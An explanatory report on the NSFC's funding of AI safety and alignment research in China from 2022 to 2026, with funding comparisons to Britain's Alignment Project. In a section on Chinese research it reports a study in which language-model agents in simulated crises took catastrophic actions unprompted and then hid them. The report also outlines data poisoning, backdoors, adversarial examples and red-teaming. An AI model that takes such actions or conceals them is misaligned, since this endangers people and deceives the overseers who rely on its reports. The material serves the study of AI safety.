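The NSFC included safety topics in several AI calls between 2022 and 2024, but most of those topics were about protecting models and data from attackers. Two special calls from its information sciences department and part of the 2024 call on AI in business covered alignment, which means making an AI system act on the aims and values its developers or users intend. None of the major research plan's five calls has a topic on alignment.

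### Three different problems

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) can mean either "safety" or "security". Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, says in Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) that it is sometimes unclear which meaning the authors of Chinese policy documents intend. The NSFC's safety topics cover three problems:

- Security and robustness: does a system keep working correctly, and keep its data private, when someone attacks it?
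- Reliability on unfamiliar data: does it still work, or at least signal doubt, when its inputs differ from its training data?
- Alignment: does it pursue the aims that its developers or users intend?

A model that looks for tumours in X-rays has a security problem if an attacker can hide a tumour by altering the image slightly. It has a reliability problem if it fails when the hospital buys a new scanner. It has an alignment problem if its developers rewarded it for agreeing with doctors and it learned to repeat the doctors' first guess instead of examining the image.

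Small alterations can have large effects because a model adds up many inputs. Suppose a simple model multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and classifies the image as showing a tumour if the total is above zero. An attacker takes an image that scores 1 and changes every pixel by 0.02, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction lowers the score. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0002, but together they lower it by 2, to −1, and the model classifies the image as showing no tumour. A common defence is to add altered images, with the correct labels, to the training data.

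Attackers can also interfere earlier, by slipping harmful examples into the training data. This is called data poisoning, and it can plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a secret trigger.

### Safety in the major research plan

The table lists the safety topics in the plan's calls and the two special calls, in order of date.

| Call | Safety topics | What they cover |
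|---|---|---|
| Major research plan, 2022 | 2 of 12 | Attacks, privacy, unfamiliar data |
| Major research plan, 2023 | 1 of 18 | Privacy, attacks |
| Generative AI, December 2023 | 1 of 6 | Alignment |
| Major research plan, 2024 | 1 of 19 | Attacks, privacy, ratings of models |
| Data science and AI, November 2024 | 3 of 12 | Testing of agents, controllable models, alignment |
| Major research plan, 2025 | 0 of 17 | None |
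| Major research plan, 2026 | 0 of 11 | None |

The NSFC defined safety most broadly in 2022. Its cultivation topic on "safe and reliable next-generation AI" covered adversarial examples, poisoning and backdoors, as well as noisy data and data unlike the training set. The NSFC also wanted models to use causal knowledge in making decisions, since causal relationships tend to be more stable than correlations.

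That year's key support topic on private computation had more money per grant and a more precise goal. Teams had to find provably secure ways to train models on data held by several owners who would not share it. They also had to develop a way to release data that met the anonymity rules in China's Personal Information Protection Law and reduced a model's accuracy by at most 1%.

Several parties can compute something together without sharing their data. For example, three hospitals may want to know how many cancer patients they have in total without revealing their own numbers. Each splits its number into three random parts, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. A hospital with 120 patients might use 500, −300 and −80. Each hospital then adds up the three parts it holds and announces the result. The three results add up to the true total, and no hospital has seen another's number.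 Training a neural network this way takes a vast number of such exchanges, which is why the NSFC asked for methods that were practical as well as secure.

In 2023 the NSFC made attacks and defences part of a cultivation topic on privacy and no longer included unfamiliar data in the safety work. In 2024 it renamed the topic "security problems of AI" and added methods for rating the fairness and reliability of data and models, including large models. In both years it also asked for research on how machine-learning frameworks can interfere with, damage or control models. This probably refers to attacks through the software that developers use to build models, rather than to people losing control of an AI system.

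The NSFC had no topic on safety in 2025, although it listed the detection of unfamiliar data under a topic on basic theory. It also hoped that combining logic with deep learning would make AI systems more reliable.

In 2026 the NSFC included "risk-constrained planning" in its integration topic on world models. Such a planner looks for the action with the best expected result among those whose probability of harm is below a set limit. Suppose a robot can take a 20-second route with a 3% risk of collision or a 35-second route with a 0.1% risk. With a limit of 1%, it must take the slower one. But the method depends on the world model's estimates. If the model wrongly estimates the fast route's risk at 0.5%, the robot will take that route. The NSFC therefore also wanted teams to measure the model's uncertainty and prepare it for rare events. This concerns physical safety and reliability, since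 people choose the robot's goal and the limit.

The Chinese word for alignment, 对齐, appears in the plan's calls, but with a different meaning than in AI safety. In 2024 it referred to matching different kinds of data, such as text and images, and in 2026 to matching tissue images with written diagnoses. A keyword search would therefore overstate how much of the plan concerns AI alignment.

The NSFC gave no reason for dropping the safety topic. One likely cause is that it cut cultivation topics from 11 to five in 2025, and safety had been only a cultivation topic since 2023. Another is that the information sciences department had published its own call with three safety topics two months earlier.

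Four of the 77 topics in the five calls were about safety. If the NSFC had divided the money for each type of grant equally among its topics, safety would have received roughly 10 million yuan, or about 5% of the planned total. The real amount could be quite different, since some topics may have received nothing.

### The 2023 call on generative AI

In December 2023 the information sciences department published a call for basic research on generative AI. The NSFC planned six special projects of 0.5 million yuan each (about $70,000), to run from March 2024 to February 2025. It wanted to make models safer at every stage, from the choice of training data onwards. The six topics were:

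- how abilities such as step-by-step reasoning emerge in large models
- more efficient network designs
- cheaper training and use of models, including on Chinese hardware
- alignment with human values and safety
- automatic evaluation of what models produce
- models for particular fields, such as finance and medicine

The NSFC offered six grants for six topics and probably intended one for each, so alignment would have received 0.5 million yuan. That is about as much as an average general grant, but for one year instead of four. The evaluation topic also included safety, since teams had to test whether a model's output was harmless as well as accurate, useful and logical.

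The NSFC wanted alignment methods that last, work in new situations and resist attacks. These are known weaknesses of the standard approach, in which people compare pairs of answers and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, it predicts that people will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

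A lead of 2 points corresponds to about 88%. Developers then train the main model to produce answers with high scores. But the reward model has learned from a limited set of comparisons, so the main model may find high-scoring answers that people would dislike. Users can also word a harmful request in a way the training did not cover.

The NSFC did not specify which human values it meant. China's registration process for generative AI services includes tests for discrimination, content and other domestic concerns, according to the review of 2024 in *AI Safety in China* by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. A team could reasonably treat these requirements as part of value alignment, along with the more general aim of avoiding harm.

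### The 2024 call on data science and AI

The department's next call, in November 2024, was much larger. The NSFC planned 10–15 two-year grants with total direct costs of 35 million yuan. It divided 12 topics into three groups: the data behind AI, new techniques for generative AI, and governance and safety. Applicants did not have to cover a whole topic, and the NSFC encouraged universities to apply with companies.

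The first of the three safety topics was testing AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. The NSFC wanted ways to find security and privacy risks in how agents perceive, plan and work together. It also wanted research on transfer attacks, in which an attacker develops a trick on one model and uses it against another without needing to see how the second model works inside.

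The second topic was a theory of models that are inherently safe and controllable. It included reverse-engineering a network's neurons and displaying the results, which is closer to mechanistic interpretability than anything the NSFC named in the major research plan. Teams could also look for and correct abnormal behaviour.

Much of this second topic, however, was about protecting the copyright of models. A developer can train a model to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs, then check whether a suspected copy gives the same answers. This is technically a backdoor planted by the owner. It helps companies prove theft but does little to make a model safe for its users.

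The third topic combined alignment, fairness and the detection of AI-generated content. For alignment, the NSFC asked for research on its principles and on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Even a good result in such tests leaves some risk. If testers draw 1,000 typical requests at random and find no harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, with 95% confidence, or up to 3,000 harmful answers a day in a service that answers a million requests daily.

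The NSFC did not set a sum for each topic, but an even split among the 12 would give each about 2.9 million yuan, and the three on safety 8.75 million together.

Other topics in the call were also relevant to safety. Two included ways to reduce false statements by large models. Another was about giving models a personality and a better sense of emotion, so that they could improve users' moods and change their behaviour, with tests in psychological counselling. A model that can do this could also manipulate people, but the NSFC listed the topic under new techniques and did not mention the danger.

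Both calls were published before grants were awarded, so they don't show which teams won or how much money each topic received. The six grants on generative AI were due to end in February 2025, and those on data science and AI end on 31 December 2026. The final reports from the generative AI call should therefore be the first to show what an NSFC grant for alignment achieved.

### Concordia AI's criticism

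In January 2024, Sixth Tone reported Concordia AI's view that the Chinese state had yet to invest heavily in safety research, whether through NSFC grants or government plans and pilots. The article mentioned the December 2023 call but left open whether it marked a change.

That call's six grants totalled 3 million yuan, which was too little to answer the criticism. The 2024 call was more serious, but 8.75 million yuan for its three safety topics would be about what the NSFC planned to spend on a single integration project in 2025 (8–12 million). Neither call is "major" if that means a large programme devoted to safety.

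Some Chinese experts have proposed reserving a minimum share of AI funding for safety. In November 2023, Zhang Ya-Qin, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua University, suggested 10% of capital, according to Sixth Tone. That same month, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other Chinese academics signed an international appeal for a third of AI research and development funding to go to safety.

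If the funding is split equally, the safety topics in the major research plan and the two special calls would receive about 20 million yuan, or 8% of the planned money. That is close to Zhang's figure but far below a third. Most of that money is for security and privacy. The two topics that included alignment would receive about 3.4 million yuan, or 1.5% of the planned money.

How much this matters depends partly on whether security research also helps with alignment. Ding argues that efforts to deal with the risks of more advanced AI can build on security research. For example, poisoned data can change how a model behaves, so a method that finds backdoors could also reveal some hidden bad behaviour. But a system can pursue the wrong aim without being attacked, and most of the security work in these calls would not detect that.

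These figures also leave out general grants and the AI calls whose text is not public, either of which could include safety research. The NSFC is also not the only source of state support. Concordia AI reported in its review of 2024 that Beijing and Shanghai had set up AI safety and governance labs that year, though there had been no further news of the Shanghai lab's activity, and that at least three government-backed institutions had published safety tests for advanced models. Concordia AI's original criticism therefore applies better to the NSFC's calls than to the Chinese state as a whole, although the cost of these other efforts is unclear.

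Officials have since become more concerned about the risks that the NSFC's public calls cover least. In September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss of control over AI systems and the combination of AI with biology. Neither risk is a topic in the major research plan or the two special calls.

### What Chinese safety researchers publish

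Chinese researchers have published far more on AI safety since the NSFC's first special call. Concordia AI's database contains a couple of papers a month for 2023 and 50–60 a month by mid-2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. Many of them go well beyond the topics in the NSFC's calls. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes three from early 2025:

- *Nuclear Deployed*, with contributors from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, tested whether AI agents would take catastrophic actions in simulated crises such as wars. The team ran 14,400 simulations with 12 large language models. Many models chose harmful actions without any malicious instruction and then tried to hide them. Models with stronger reasoning were often more deceptive.
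- Researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University found that certain attention heads, which are small components of a model, respond to unsafe requests in models that handle both images and text. They used these heads to detect an attack before the model answered. The success rate of attacks fell from 80% to under 5%, and the models remained useful for normal requests.
- A team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the company Xiaohongshu studied how people could supervise an AI system that surpasses them. In its experiments, people often found it easier to judge a critique of a critique than to judge the original answer. Current models did badly when they had to criticise their own work in this way.

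Concordia AI does not name the funders of these papers, so they are evidence of what Chinese researchers study, not of what NSFC money has produced. The second paper resembles the 2024 topic on reverse-engineering neurons, but it came out in the first month of that call's grants, so it is very unlikely to have resulted from them. Each paper's funding statement should show whether the NSFC helped fund it.

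The NSFC's general grants may well have paid for part of this growth. Concordia AI counted 28 main Chinese safety research groups in 2026, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). University researchers are the NSFC's usual applicants.

Researchers outside such institutions have fewer options. EconoTimes quotes the writer Nick Corvino as saying that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". They could not apply to the two special calls, because the NSFC excluded applicants who had no employer or whose employer was not a host institution.

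### The British Alignment Project

Britain has a separate fund for alignment, the Alignment Project. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million and has since grown to £27 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and chose 60.

At roughly 9 yuan to the pound, £27 million is about 240 million yuan, more than the planned total for all five calls of the NSFC's major research plan and nearly 30 times the illustrative 8.75 million yuan for the three safety topics of 2024. But the £27 million is the British fund's total and also has to pay for at least one more round. If the first 60 grants used all of it, they would average £450,000, or about 4 million yuan. The real average is probably lower, and may not be far above the 2–3 million yuan that the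 NSFC planned per grant in 2024.

The British fund is open to researchers worldwide and combines money from governments, charities and companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The NSFC's 35 million yuan comes from its own funds and goes to teams at Chinese host institutions. It covers only direct costs, and it buys more research time in China than its exchange value would in Britain or America.

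The British fund also defines alignment more broadly. One of its grants funds work at Stanford University on a training procedure whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce. The NSFC supports similar research on training dynamics without describing it as safety. Counting its 2026 integration topic on that subject would add 3–5 million yuan to the Chinese total. But the Stanford team will test whether it can steer training away from misaligned solutions, while the NSFC asked for a network design that performs better and rules for choosing training settings.
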